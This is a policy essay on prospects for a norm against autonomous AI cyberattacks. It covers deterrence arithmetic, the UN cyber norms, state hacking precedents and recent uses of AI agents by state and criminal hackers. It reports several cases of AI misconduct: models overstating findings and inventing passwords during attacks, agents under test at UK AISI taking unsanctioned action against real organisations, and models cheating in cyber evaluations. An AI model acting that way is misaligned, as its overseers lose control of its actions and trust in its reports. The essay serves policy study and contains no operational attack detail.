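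Logs are the most promising partial solution. An article in Just Security calls for tamper-proof records of any AI operations under the American contractor program, with reports to Congress when an agent exceeds its limits. To reassure rivals, a government could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each log when it is made and disclose the log itself only if a dispute arose. Rivals could then be confident that nobody had rewritten the log, but they could not be sure that the government had logged every operation. Few governments would also be willing to disclose a log that listed their targets.

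A cyber norm might not need inspections, since the taboo against gas weapons formed without them. But gas attacks left casualties that everyone could see. A state that can neither inspect its rivals' autonomous cyber agents nor recognize when they are being used has to rely on catching violators afterward.

### How large a penalty would have to be

A calculation with invented figures shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose victims detect 80 percent of violations. In 60 percent of the detected cases, investigators identify the responsible state and enough other governments believe them. In 20 percent of the cases where both happen, investigators can also prove that the attack was autonomous.

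Under a means rule, a violation is punished only if all three happen, so 9.6 percent of violations lead to punishment (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096). A government that weighs only gains and penalties will hold back if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. At these odds, the penalty itself has to be more than about ten times the gain.

Under a target rule, nobody has to prove autonomy, so the last factor disappears. 48 percent of violations then lead to punishment, and a penalty of slightly more than twice the gain is enough. Changing one assumption at a time gives a rough idea of which factors matter.

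| Assumption | Means rule: violations punished | Means rule: penalty needed | Target rule: violations punished | Target rule: penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 9.6% | 10.4 times the gain | 48% | 2.1 times the gain |
| Victims detect every attack | 12% | 8.3 times | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Proof of autonomy succeeds in 50% of cases | 24% | 4.2 times | 48% | 2.1 times |
| Accepted attribution falls to 30% | 4.8% | 20.8 times | 24% | 4.2 times |

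Perfect detection would barely help enforce the means rule, because the main obstacle would still be proving that an attack was autonomous. Better access to model companies' records would help much more. If agents became good at imitating other attackers, both rules would weaken by the same proportion, but enforcing the means rule would require penalties that no government is likely to impose over a single hack.

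The comparison is somewhat unfair to the means rule, which also covers autonomous attacks on military targets. A target rule permits those attacks, so it has better odds but is meant to prevent less. If both rules existed, an autonomous attack on a hospital would break both, and accusers could punish it without settling whether it was autonomous.

The calculation also treats every violation alike, although victims would notice nearly every blackout and might miss most spying, and investigators would work harder on an attack that killed people. It leaves out false accusations, which would become more common if governments lowered their standard of proof to punish more violators. It assumes that punishment follows proof, but many governments would hesitate to punish a nuclear power or a major trading partner. It also leaves out delay, even though a penalty that arrives nine years later, perhaps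 under a different government, is a weak deterrent.

Repeated violations raise the chance of punishment. If the odds were the same each time and the cases were independent, a state that broke the means rule ten times would have about a 64 percent chance of being punished at least once. A state that cared about its reputation might find that risk too high, even if each attack seemed worth the risk on its own.

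Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that a public promise reassures others only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. As AI improves, the gain from breaking the promise could exceed a penalty that once seemed severe, and a later government may want different things from the one that made the promise.

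Above all, the calculation assumes that leaders weigh the odds. Governments probably do this while a norm is young, but a taboo is supposed to stop them from doing it at all.

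## Whether existing rules on state hacking have changed behavior

States have had written rules about hacking one another since 2015, long enough to see whether the rules changed their behavior. That year, government experts at the UN drew up eleven voluntary norms, and the United States and China promised each other not to steal business secrets. Neither text mentions AI, but both are relevant to a norm against autonomous cyberattacks because the same governments would have to adopt it and would have similar reasons to break it.

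### The eleven norms

Experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the UN norms in June 2015. Eight of the norms ask states to cooperate on security, consider all the evidence after an incident, help each other against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, assist states whose infrastructure is attacked, keep supply chains trustworthy, and encourage people to report software flaws.

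The other three norms set limits. A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts. It should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who respond to cyberattacks. And it should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its service to the public.

The infrastructure norm is a target rule, so it covers an attack by an AI agent as well as one by human hackers. Brazil's delegate made a similar point about all eleven norms at the UN in July 2026, arguing that they had stayed relevant because they focus on actions rather than technologies. (The delegates' remarks come from automatic transcripts of the meetings, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), which include some interpreters' wording.)

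The norm has large gaps, though. The 2015 text covers only activity that violates a state's obligations under international law. UN members kept that limit when they reaffirmed the norms by consensus in July 2025, at the end of a four-year working group. They agreed in the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) that norms do not prohibit anything international law otherwise allows, and that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. An army that hacked a power station in wartime could therefore argue that the station was a lawful military target and that the norm did not apply.

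Nobody checks whether states comply with the rules. Vanuatu's delegate asked in July 2026 how states would know that others were meeting their commitments. The EU has published an account of its own efforts. The working group had drafted a voluntary checklist, but Russia said it would not accept one that became a way for some states to report to others.

Most of the available evidence of compliance concerns norms that ask states to help each other and improve their own defenses. Thailand has written the norms into its national cybersecurity plan. Tonga's delegate thanked the countries that came to its aid after ransomware encrypted the national health information system. These are real changes in behavior, but a government can build an emergency response team and still attack its neighbor's power grid.

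### The first session of the Global Mechanism

The working group's permanent successor at the UN, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. Before the session, Meyer wrote in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced efforts to devise norms. AI came up constantly at the session. Delegates described it as a force multiplier that finds software flaws automatically, speeds up attacks and helps less skilled attackers, according to a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute (*Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, 2026). The Red Cross warned of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation.

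China came closest to proposing a rule on AI. Its delegate wanted new norms on several subjects, including a "barrier" for the most advanced models, but did not explain what the barrier would stop. China also proposed expanding the norm against damaging critical infrastructure to forbid stealing key data from it. The expanded norm would cover some espionage that the 2015 norm does not forbid.

Most speakers wanted states to carry out the existing norms before writing more. Kiribati's delegate called the eleven norms promises and said the task was to keep them. South Korea and Israel also opposed new norms for now, while Iran complained that work on new ones had stalled.

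*The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (EU Cyber Direct, 2026) warns that AI is bringing kinds of autonomy that "strain norms written for human-directed conduct". Few delegates seem to have addressed that problem. Delegates spoke of AI mainly as making familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

Delegates were more specific about proxies. The EU's representative said states were using hackers they tolerate, support or control as "deniable proxies". A week earlier, the EU and Britain had accused Russia of running attacks through a network of companies, activists and criminals, and the EU had imposed sanctions on some of those involved. According to United Nations transcripts, the representative said this went against the norms on territory and critical infrastructure. Portugal described a similar network of criminals and self-styled activists working with governments' encouragement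 or consent.

States were most deeply split over whether to make the rules binding. Russia's delegate argued that voluntary norms are plainly not enough and that states can truly implement only treaty obligations. China called Russia's proposed convention a very good basis for discussion. Iran, Cuba and Venezuela also wanted binding rules. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information security association, calls progress toward such rules the mechanism's most important function.

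Ukraine replied that the UN Charter is binding and that Russia breaks it anyway. France regretted that the strongest supporters of a treaty were violating existing law. Ireland called new binding rules premature, and South Korea and Israel considered existing law enough.

Some small states objected for practical reasons. Kiribati had sent three people to New York, and one of them would have to draft its legal position in addition to their other work. Its delegate recalled that three years of negotiating the UN's cybercrime convention had taken up nearly all the delegation's capacity without improving the country's network defenses. Brazil took a middle position, arguing that binding rules and voluntary norms can reinforce each other.

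Ukraine's reply to Russia is partly persuasive, because a treaty on hacking probably won't stop a government that is willing to break the UN Charter. But the argument applies even more strongly to voluntary norms, and a treaty could at least create inspectors or a court, as the Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW. Russia's proposal is weak on this point, since Russia resists requests to report on its compliance.

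China's delegate said that the "taboo on cyber warfare" had been "blatantly breached", according to the United Nations transcript, which gives the interpreter's English. Few scholars would say that such a taboo existed, but a major cyber power evidently found it useful to talk as though everyone had once shared one.

The mechanism works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. According to EU Cyber Direct, states also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to take part, and a single objection was enough to exclude an applicant. Much now depends on two smaller working groups. One deals with emerging threats to critical infrastructure, including those from new technology, and the other with helping states defend themselves. As of early December 2026, the groups had produced no outcome because their first meetings were scheduled for December 7 to 11.

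### What states did in the meantime

Hackers switched off part of Ukraine's power grid on December 23, 2015, the same day the UN General Assembly called on states to be guided by the eleven norms.

| Operation | Whom accusers blamed | Harm | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Russian military intelligence | About 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours | EU sanctions in July 2020 and US criminal charges in October 2020 |
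| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Russian military intelligence | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | The same sanctions and charges |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military intelligence | About $10 billion in damage worldwide | Joint accusations in February 2018, US sanctions in March 2018, then the same EU sanctions and US charges |
| Ukraine's grid, October 2022 | Russian military intelligence | A power cut during a wave of missile strikes | Little beyond the existing sanctions over the invasion |
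| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in May 2023 | Hackers working for the Chinese state | No known disruption | Public warnings, and a US operation to clear infected routers |

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid are the clearest breaches of existing rules. Ukraine and Russia were fighting an undeclared war in eastern Ukraine in 2015, but that year's blackout hit ordinary households in the west of the country and served no obvious military purpose. The main penalties came more than four years later. By then the unit responsible had attacked the grid again and released NotPetya, so the slow response probably did not discourage it.

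NotPetya is nearly as clear a case. Its makers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it wiped computers at banks, ministries and an airport. It then spread through company networks to the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Russia could have claimed it never intended the damage abroad, but it denied responsibility.

Volt Typhoon is harder to judge because the 2015 norm prohibits damaging infrastructure but doesn't mention preparing to damage it. The intruders got into American communications, energy, transport and water networks and in some cases stayed for at least five years. Partly because the networks held little worth spying on, US agencies concluded that the intruders were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. China's proposed ban on stealing key data from infrastructure might cover Volt Typhoon better than the existing norm does.

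The United States has reportedly done something similar. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American hackers had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid. President Trump said the story was untrue. If this report and the previous one are right, the major powers treat getting into each other's infrastructure as acceptable, or at least worth the risk, but avoid switching it off.

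### The best test of a bilateral rule

The UN norms are broad, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often states would have committed the prohibited acts without them. The agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on September 25, 2015, is easier to test because it involved only two governments, the forbidden act was fairly specific, and security companies were already counting Chinese intrusions. Under the agreement, neither government was to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking with the aim of giving its companies a competitive advantage.

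In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported on 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. The number of new intrusions per month had fallen roughly 90 percent from its 2013 peak.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes. Xi was reorganizing the army and bringing its hackers under tighter control, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to hack for private profit. American pressure was also growing. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with stealing from American companies, and in the summer of 2015 American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.

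The agreement therefore can't have started the decline. It may have prolonged the decline by giving Xi a public promise to hold his subordinates to, but that effect can't be separated in the figures from the effect of the army's reorganization. The figures are also limited because FireEye could count only the intrusions it noticed, and China was moving much of its hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose contractors were better at hiding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that Chinese hackers tried to break into an American technology company the day after the agreement.

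Even a complete count of intrusions would not show how many violated the agreement, because the agreement allows ordinary espionage. Stealing the plans of a jet engine breaks it only if the thief means to help a company rather than an air force, and that intent is hard to establish because Chinese state-owned firms often do both commercial and military work.

The spying later resumed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two hackers who they said had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Their group had broken into more than 45 technology companies and agencies in the United States, as well as firms that manage other companies' computer systems. China called the charges fabricated, but did not say that the agreement had lapsed or that stealing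 trade secrets was acceptable.

By then the two countries were fighting a trade war, and the United States had already imposed tariffs on much of what it bought from China. China had made its promise to avoid economic punishment for hacking, and that threat was weaker once the tariffs had come for other reasons. The timing is easier to explain if China was keeping a bargain than if it had internalized a norm.

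Russia's treatment of criminal hackers followed a similar course. In June 2021, after ransomware had shut down a major American fuel pipeline, Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of sixteen sectors that were off limits to cyberattacks. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, and said it had acted at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation stopped.

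In both cases, a specific demand backed by a credible threat from top leaders seems to have worked for a while. That is encouraging for a narrow pact between Washington and Beijing, although their 2026 talks on AI have so far produced nothing as specific as the 2015 promise. It gives less reason to expect that the rule would survive a breakdown in relations.

### Do accusations build a norm?

Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis would say that counting violations misses much of how a norm develops. Their 2016 article treats a norm as an ongoing process. Some norms come from deliberate campaigns, but others grow out of habit, when people do something for long enough that they come to expect it of each other. *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, their 2020 article, applies this idea to accusations.

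When a government accuses another of hacking, it embarrasses the accused, but it also tells other governments that it considers the act wrong and invites them to agree. The accused can deny the act, defend it or change course, and other governments can join in or stay silent. If enough of these exchanges have the same result, governments may come to expect restraint that no treaty requires. A breach can therefore strengthen a norm if other governments treat it as a breach.

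Finnemore and Hollis also noticed that in the early accusations, governments seldom named the rule they thought the attacker had broken. When the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in 2018, it called the attack reckless and indiscriminate but cited no norm, so an audience could tell that the United States was angry but not what it thought was forbidden.

The accusers have since become more precise. In July 2026 the EU named the two norms it thought the use of proxies had violated. Ukraine recited the infrastructure norm and accused Russia of breaking it by attacking energy, telecommunications and transport. Russia's delegate called the charges ridiculous and accused Ukraine of being the most brazen violator of the same framework. Iran made similar accusations against the United States and Israel, but concluded that the norms had gaps.

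Rivals who agree on almost nothing now use the norms as a common standard for condemning each other. This only partly supports Finnemore and Hollis, because a government risks little by accusing an enemy, and Russia did not accept that the norms limited its own conduct. Better evidence would be a government criticizing an ally for violating the norms, or refusing a useful operation because of them.

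Russia also wants a rule requiring any state that accuses another of a cyberattack to provide evidence. Indonesia asked for attribution based on objective technical standards, so the concern isn't limited to governments with something to hide. But the best evidence is often secret intelligence, so a strict requirement would stop many true accusations along with some false ones. If norms grow through accusation, it would also slow the growth of a norm against autonomous cyberattacks.

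### Deny, justify or boast

If a norm is taking hold, its violators should feel the need to explain themselves. Boasting about a violation would suggest that the norm is not taking hold, unless the violator also argued that it did not apply.

Russia has denied every attack in the table that it was accused of, but the denials are weak evidence that it is ashamed of the attacks. Since October 2022 it has openly fired missiles at Ukraine's power stations and defended the strikes by calling the stations military targets, while still denying that it hacks the same grid. It more likely denies hacking to protect its methods and people than out of shame at causing blackouts, and governments deny ordinary spying for the same reason.

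China publicly denies any connection with Volt Typhoon and has accused American agencies of inventing it. But according to *The Wall Street Journal*, Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and the Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning. If they were right, China was using the operation to threaten the United States while publicly denying it.

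Some governments do boast of cyberattacks. Ukraine's military intelligence service announced in December 2023 that it had wiped the databases of Russia's tax service, and Russia's delegate complained at the UN that Ukrainian officials brag about such attacks. Ukraine can at least appeal to a rule by justifying them as self-defense against an invader. President Trump offered less of a justification in January 2026. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Trump said that the lights in Caracas had gone out because of "a certain expertise" the United States had. Many people understood him to mean a cyberattack, though he did not say so.

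The US president's boast about the attack on Caracas's power grid damages the norm more than another Russian denial would. Power grids are the standard example of critical infrastructure, and the United States has spent a decade telling other governments not to attack them. A president who felt bound by the norm, or even worried about how others would see a breach of it, would have kept quiet or explained why the attack was lawful.

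### Difficulty and fear

States have carried out few cyberattacks that caused serious physical damage or long blackouts, but this may be because such attacks are hard to carry out rather than because norms restrain states. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who has studied cyberattacks on Ukraine, argues that hackers can seldom achieve speed, intensity and control at once. The attackers of 2015 spent months preparing a blackout that Ukrainian engineers ended within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. In 2016 they used more automated malware, and the blackout lasted an hour. NotPetya was fast and did enormous damage, but its makers lost control of it.

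Fear of retaliation explains other parts of the record. In 2018 American officials said that Russian hackers had reached the control rooms of US electric utilities and could have cut off power. They did not, although Russian hackers had already caused two blackouts in Ukraine. The norm against attacking infrastructure applies equally to both countries. The obvious difference is that the United States could hit back much harder. Fear of retaliation similarly explains why Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia while the European powers held back from using it on each other.

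Norms can reinforce fear, though, because a government is more likely to fear retaliation for crossing a line that everyone recognizes. Biden tried to draw such a line with his list of sixteen sectors.

Isolating the norm's effect would require a case in which a state had a reason to attack a weak country's infrastructure, could easily do so without getting caught, and chose not to. Kiribati offers a partial example. Its delegate told the UN that the country could neither prevent a state's cyberattack nor respond to one, and that international law was its only defense. No state is known to have attacked its infrastructure, but it is hard to identify one with a reason to do so.

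AI agents could make it easier to test whether the norm or technical difficulty has restrained governments, since they would reduce the months of skilled work that causing a blackout has required. If difficulty has been the main restraint, attacks on weak countries should become more common as agents spread, while attacks on nuclear powers stay rare. If the norm has restrained governments more than the record suggests, some will have a working agent inside an enemy's grid and leave the power on even when the enemy cannot retaliate. Outsiders would have trouble recognizing such restraint, because a government that held back would probably keep its access secret.

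## How far autonomous cyberattacks have already spread

Hackers linked to China and Russia have used AI agents that spy and steal, and so have criminals and at least one political activist. Governments banned gas shells in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995 before armies had used either widely, but it is too late to do the same for these agents. None of the best-documented cases involves an agent blacking out a city or wrecking equipment, so a norm against destructive attacks could still form before such attacks become common.

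### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude model to try to break into roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions.

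Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. At its busiest, it made several requests a second, far faster than a person could type. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defense, reports that this came to only four to six decision points.

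The campaign might have formally satisfied even a strict human-control rule, because a person approved both the break-in and the theft. But the approvals were brief. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours working through a database, and a person then reviewed the results in five to 20 minutes. Anyone reviewing that much work that quickly has to trust the AI's summary, but Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

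Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to look for. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator worried by the news that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Other critics pointed out that the hackers relied on common open-source tools, and argued that AI agents could not yet carry out long attacks without human help.

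The complaint about evidence was fair, because only Anthropic had the full records and it profits when people think its models are powerful. The doubts about ability became harder to defend within months, when government testers watched models complete long simulated attacks on their own. Anthropic itself had said that the operation used common tools, which hurts the prospects for a norm because an operation built from free software is easier for others to copy.

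### Who has used agents since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated. The table lists the operations roughly from least to most autonomous.

| Attackers | Aim | Reach | What the AI did |
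|---|---|---|---|
| A group whose methods match Russian state espionage | Espionage | Targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Carried out parts of the break-ins, with a person choosing each target |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates | Espionage | Targeted about 50 organizations | Searched for software flaws and collected documents unattended, but people took part in break-ins |
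| A Russian-speaking criminal group | Theft and extortion | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Attacked websites without supervision |
| One French-speaking activist | Exposing political opponents | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets | Did much of the scouting and theft with little supervision |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a crime group | Theft and extortion | In one case, took login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours | Did nearly all the work in that case |

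The evidence is better than in 2025 because this time Anthropic published technical traces, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that ties the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that American and British officials attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

It is less clear whom the Chinese speakers worked for. Their agents collected American military documents and scouted foreign governments' networks, and one member was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. But the victims they hacked by hand were all in China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not say that a government ordered it. It also warns investigators that a sophisticated attack no longer suggests a state is behind it, since a lone activist can now run one.

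These cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. It banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it describes the cases in its September report as its most notable ones. The cases still show that at least two of the three states whose support a norm would most need are connected to hackers who use agents. The third, the United States, wants agents for its army and has reportedly used Mythos in offensive operations.

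People still made the decisions that mattered most to them: whom to attack, how to profit, and whether the results were any good. Only the narrowly specialized system that Google described in November operated more autonomously.

In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's account, a person directed every step. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy and harm as separate matters, and says autonomy mainly makes attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous. This is a problem for supporters of a rule against the means of attack, because even if everyone had obeyed a ban on autonomous attacks, it would not have prevented some of the worst thefts, though it would have forbidden many minor ones.

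None of the operations was destructive. In the case closest to sabotage, ShinyHunters affiliates broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers at customers' homes. So there may still be a record of nonuse to preserve, at least for agents that shut down or destroy critical infrastructure. But it is hard to be confident, because Anthropic would not see an agent that a military ran on its own systems.

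### When the testers' own agents attacked

Some cyberattacks in 2026 had no human attacker behind them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July took thousands of separate actions, according to *BlueSTAR*. Anthropic later described four incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The company searched its other test transcripts and found no others as serious.

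A British case matters more legally. On July 28, 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving their systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. Because UK AISI is part of the government, its agents' actions would probably count as Britain's own under the rules on state responsibility that Haataja describes, even though nobody had ordered them.

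UK AISI disclosed the incident and published a technical report. A norm would need governments to disclose accidents this openly, but that is easier for a testing institute than it would be for an intelligence agency.

### How well the models hack

UK AISI has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It sets them short challenges that each test a particular skill, and also puts them in "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

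In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year earlier, no model had solved any. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. By July, four closed models and Kimi K3 had finished it. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested jointly shortly before it became available to download.

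| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, as tested in April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Best American closed models, by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 17 | 1 |

The July figures come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They are already old, and newer models such as OpenAI's Astra would probably do better.

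UK AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. The institute can no longer measure the best models properly this way, because Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and there were no harder ones to give it.

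A simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, though. The Last Ones has no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model begins with access to the network. Its designers also made sure that a route to the end existed. UK AISI had not tested Mythos Preview against active defenses, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* also reports that the institute found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may be too high.

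Other evidence suggests that ordinary defenses don't always stop these attacks. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests built to resemble company networks more closely, models completed a "non-trivial fraction" of the attacks and got past protective software on some machines. The Russian group in Anthropic's account used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it when they had.

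### The falling price of an attempt

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long. A run of 100 million tokens on one of UK AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At advertised prices, the same amount of work cost an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also Chinese and open-weight.

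DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get far on the range, so it is fairer to compare costs only on tasks that both models solved every time. On those, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about one forty-fifth as much. The two models were released only five months apart.

Low prices also make unreliable models useful. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At $85 a run, this would cost less than $1,900. (Kimi K3's actual cost may differ, and ten attempts give only a rough idea of its success rate.)

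On a real network, the first few failed attempts might alert the defenders. This is a bigger problem for a government that wants to get into one particular power company than for a criminal, who can try a hundred companies once each and rob the ten he gets into. Cheap attempts therefore favor attackers who don't need a specific target. Anthropic similarly expects lower costs to make more victims worth attacking.

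Attacks that use newly disclosed flaws are getting cheaper as well. In October 2026 Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reported in *Open-weight models* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, and that it did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

Some attackers pay nothing because they use stolen access keys. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on such keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key to attack others for about three weeks. The keys' legitimate owners were billed and, at first glance, appeared responsible for the attacks.

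### How long a few suppliers can hold back

Anthropic had expected to stay ahead for at least six months after it withheld Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. GPT-5.5 finished the challenge The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of shorter challenges, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A norm among suppliers could survive this because OpenAI can also refuse customers and watch for misuse, but open-weight models pose a greater problem.

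UK AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months, using GLM-5.3. The two organizations use different tests, and the best closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, so the later estimate doesn't show that the gap is widening again. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones only about three months after the first model did, though much less reliably than the best closed models.

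Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may partly explain the short gap. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reported that in September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling its models, and three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing so systematically. If the accusations are true, selling access to a model lets others copy some of its ability. Withholding a model altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, should protect it better.

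Half a year is a short time to establish a norm that relies on suppliers. The campaign to ban land mines had already run for years when it entered its fastest phase, and even then it took about seven months to double its supporters. Anybody could probably download an attack agent as good as today's before a similar number of governments had agreed that nobody should use one.

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release, whereas a chemical company can reduce the supply of a poison by no longer making its ingredients. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI says that people who have the model can often undo this training easily. Kimi K3 attempted attacks in the tests even with its safeguards in place. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, acknowledged that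 it could not control how people used the model after release.

So a suppliers' norm would need the cooperation of every developer near the frontier, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. They have a respectable argument for publishing, because open models can help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after American models' safeguards kept them from helping. According to Axios, the Trump administration appeared in August to be considering ways to regulate open models, but an American rule would not bind Chinese developers.

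The lag still gives defenders time to fix flaws, and the best-protected targets may be vulnerable only to the newest models. But it can't keep ordinary attack agents scarce, so a norm would have to restrain people and governments that already have them.

### What governments say about attack agents

The United States has been the most open about wanting autonomous attack agents. Its March 2026 cyber strategy pledges to adopt agentic AI for network defense and disruption, and "disruption" presumably covers operations such as the one against Trickbot. Any government that wants attack agents can cite the strategy as a precedent. If it had mentioned only defense, American diplomats could have cited it when asking other governments to hold back.

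China urges restraint in general terms and says little about its own hackers. A position paper it presented to a UN arms control conference in December 2021 asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and to keep weapons under human control. But in April 2024 China's military set up a separate Cyberspace Force, and its strategists have written for years about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI plays a central part. After Anthropic accused a Chinese state group of hacking in 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking.

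Russia's position is less consistent. It asks for a binding UN treaty on state hacking but resists binding rules in the talks on autonomous weapons, even though an attack agent is both a hacking tool and an autonomous weapon. Russia's defense minister told parliament in 2017 that Russia had "information operations troops", yet Moscow denies the cyberattacks that other governments attribute to it.

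Britain admits to hacking its adversaries. In a 2023 guide, its National Cyber Force promised that its operations would be "accountable, precise and calibrated". A government could argue that a well-made autonomous agent is more precise and calibrated than a tired human team, so the promise does not rule out using one.

None of these four governments has promised not to use attack agents, but their statements are compatible with narrower commitments. China and Britain both say they want humans to stay in control of AI, and none of the four claims a right to attack civilian infrastructure with agents. However, public statements are weak evidence about secret programs, and the intelligence services most likely to use agents first are also the least likely to announce it.

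### What still holds attackers back

Some analysts think claims about autonomous attacks are exaggerated. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in the months after the Mythos announcement, calls such attacks "largely aspirational". It argues that AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. It also argues that moderately skilled attackers gain the most, because elite state hackers could already carry out these attacks and beginners can't tell when the AI has made a mistake.

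The main example CSIS cites is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. One person used Claude and ChatGPT to scout hundreds of servers and did far more than they could have alone, but still directed every stage. CSIS also cites LAMEHUG, malware in which Russian military hackers embedded requests to an AI model. The security company CrowdStrike judged that the AI had not made the malware meaningfully more effective.

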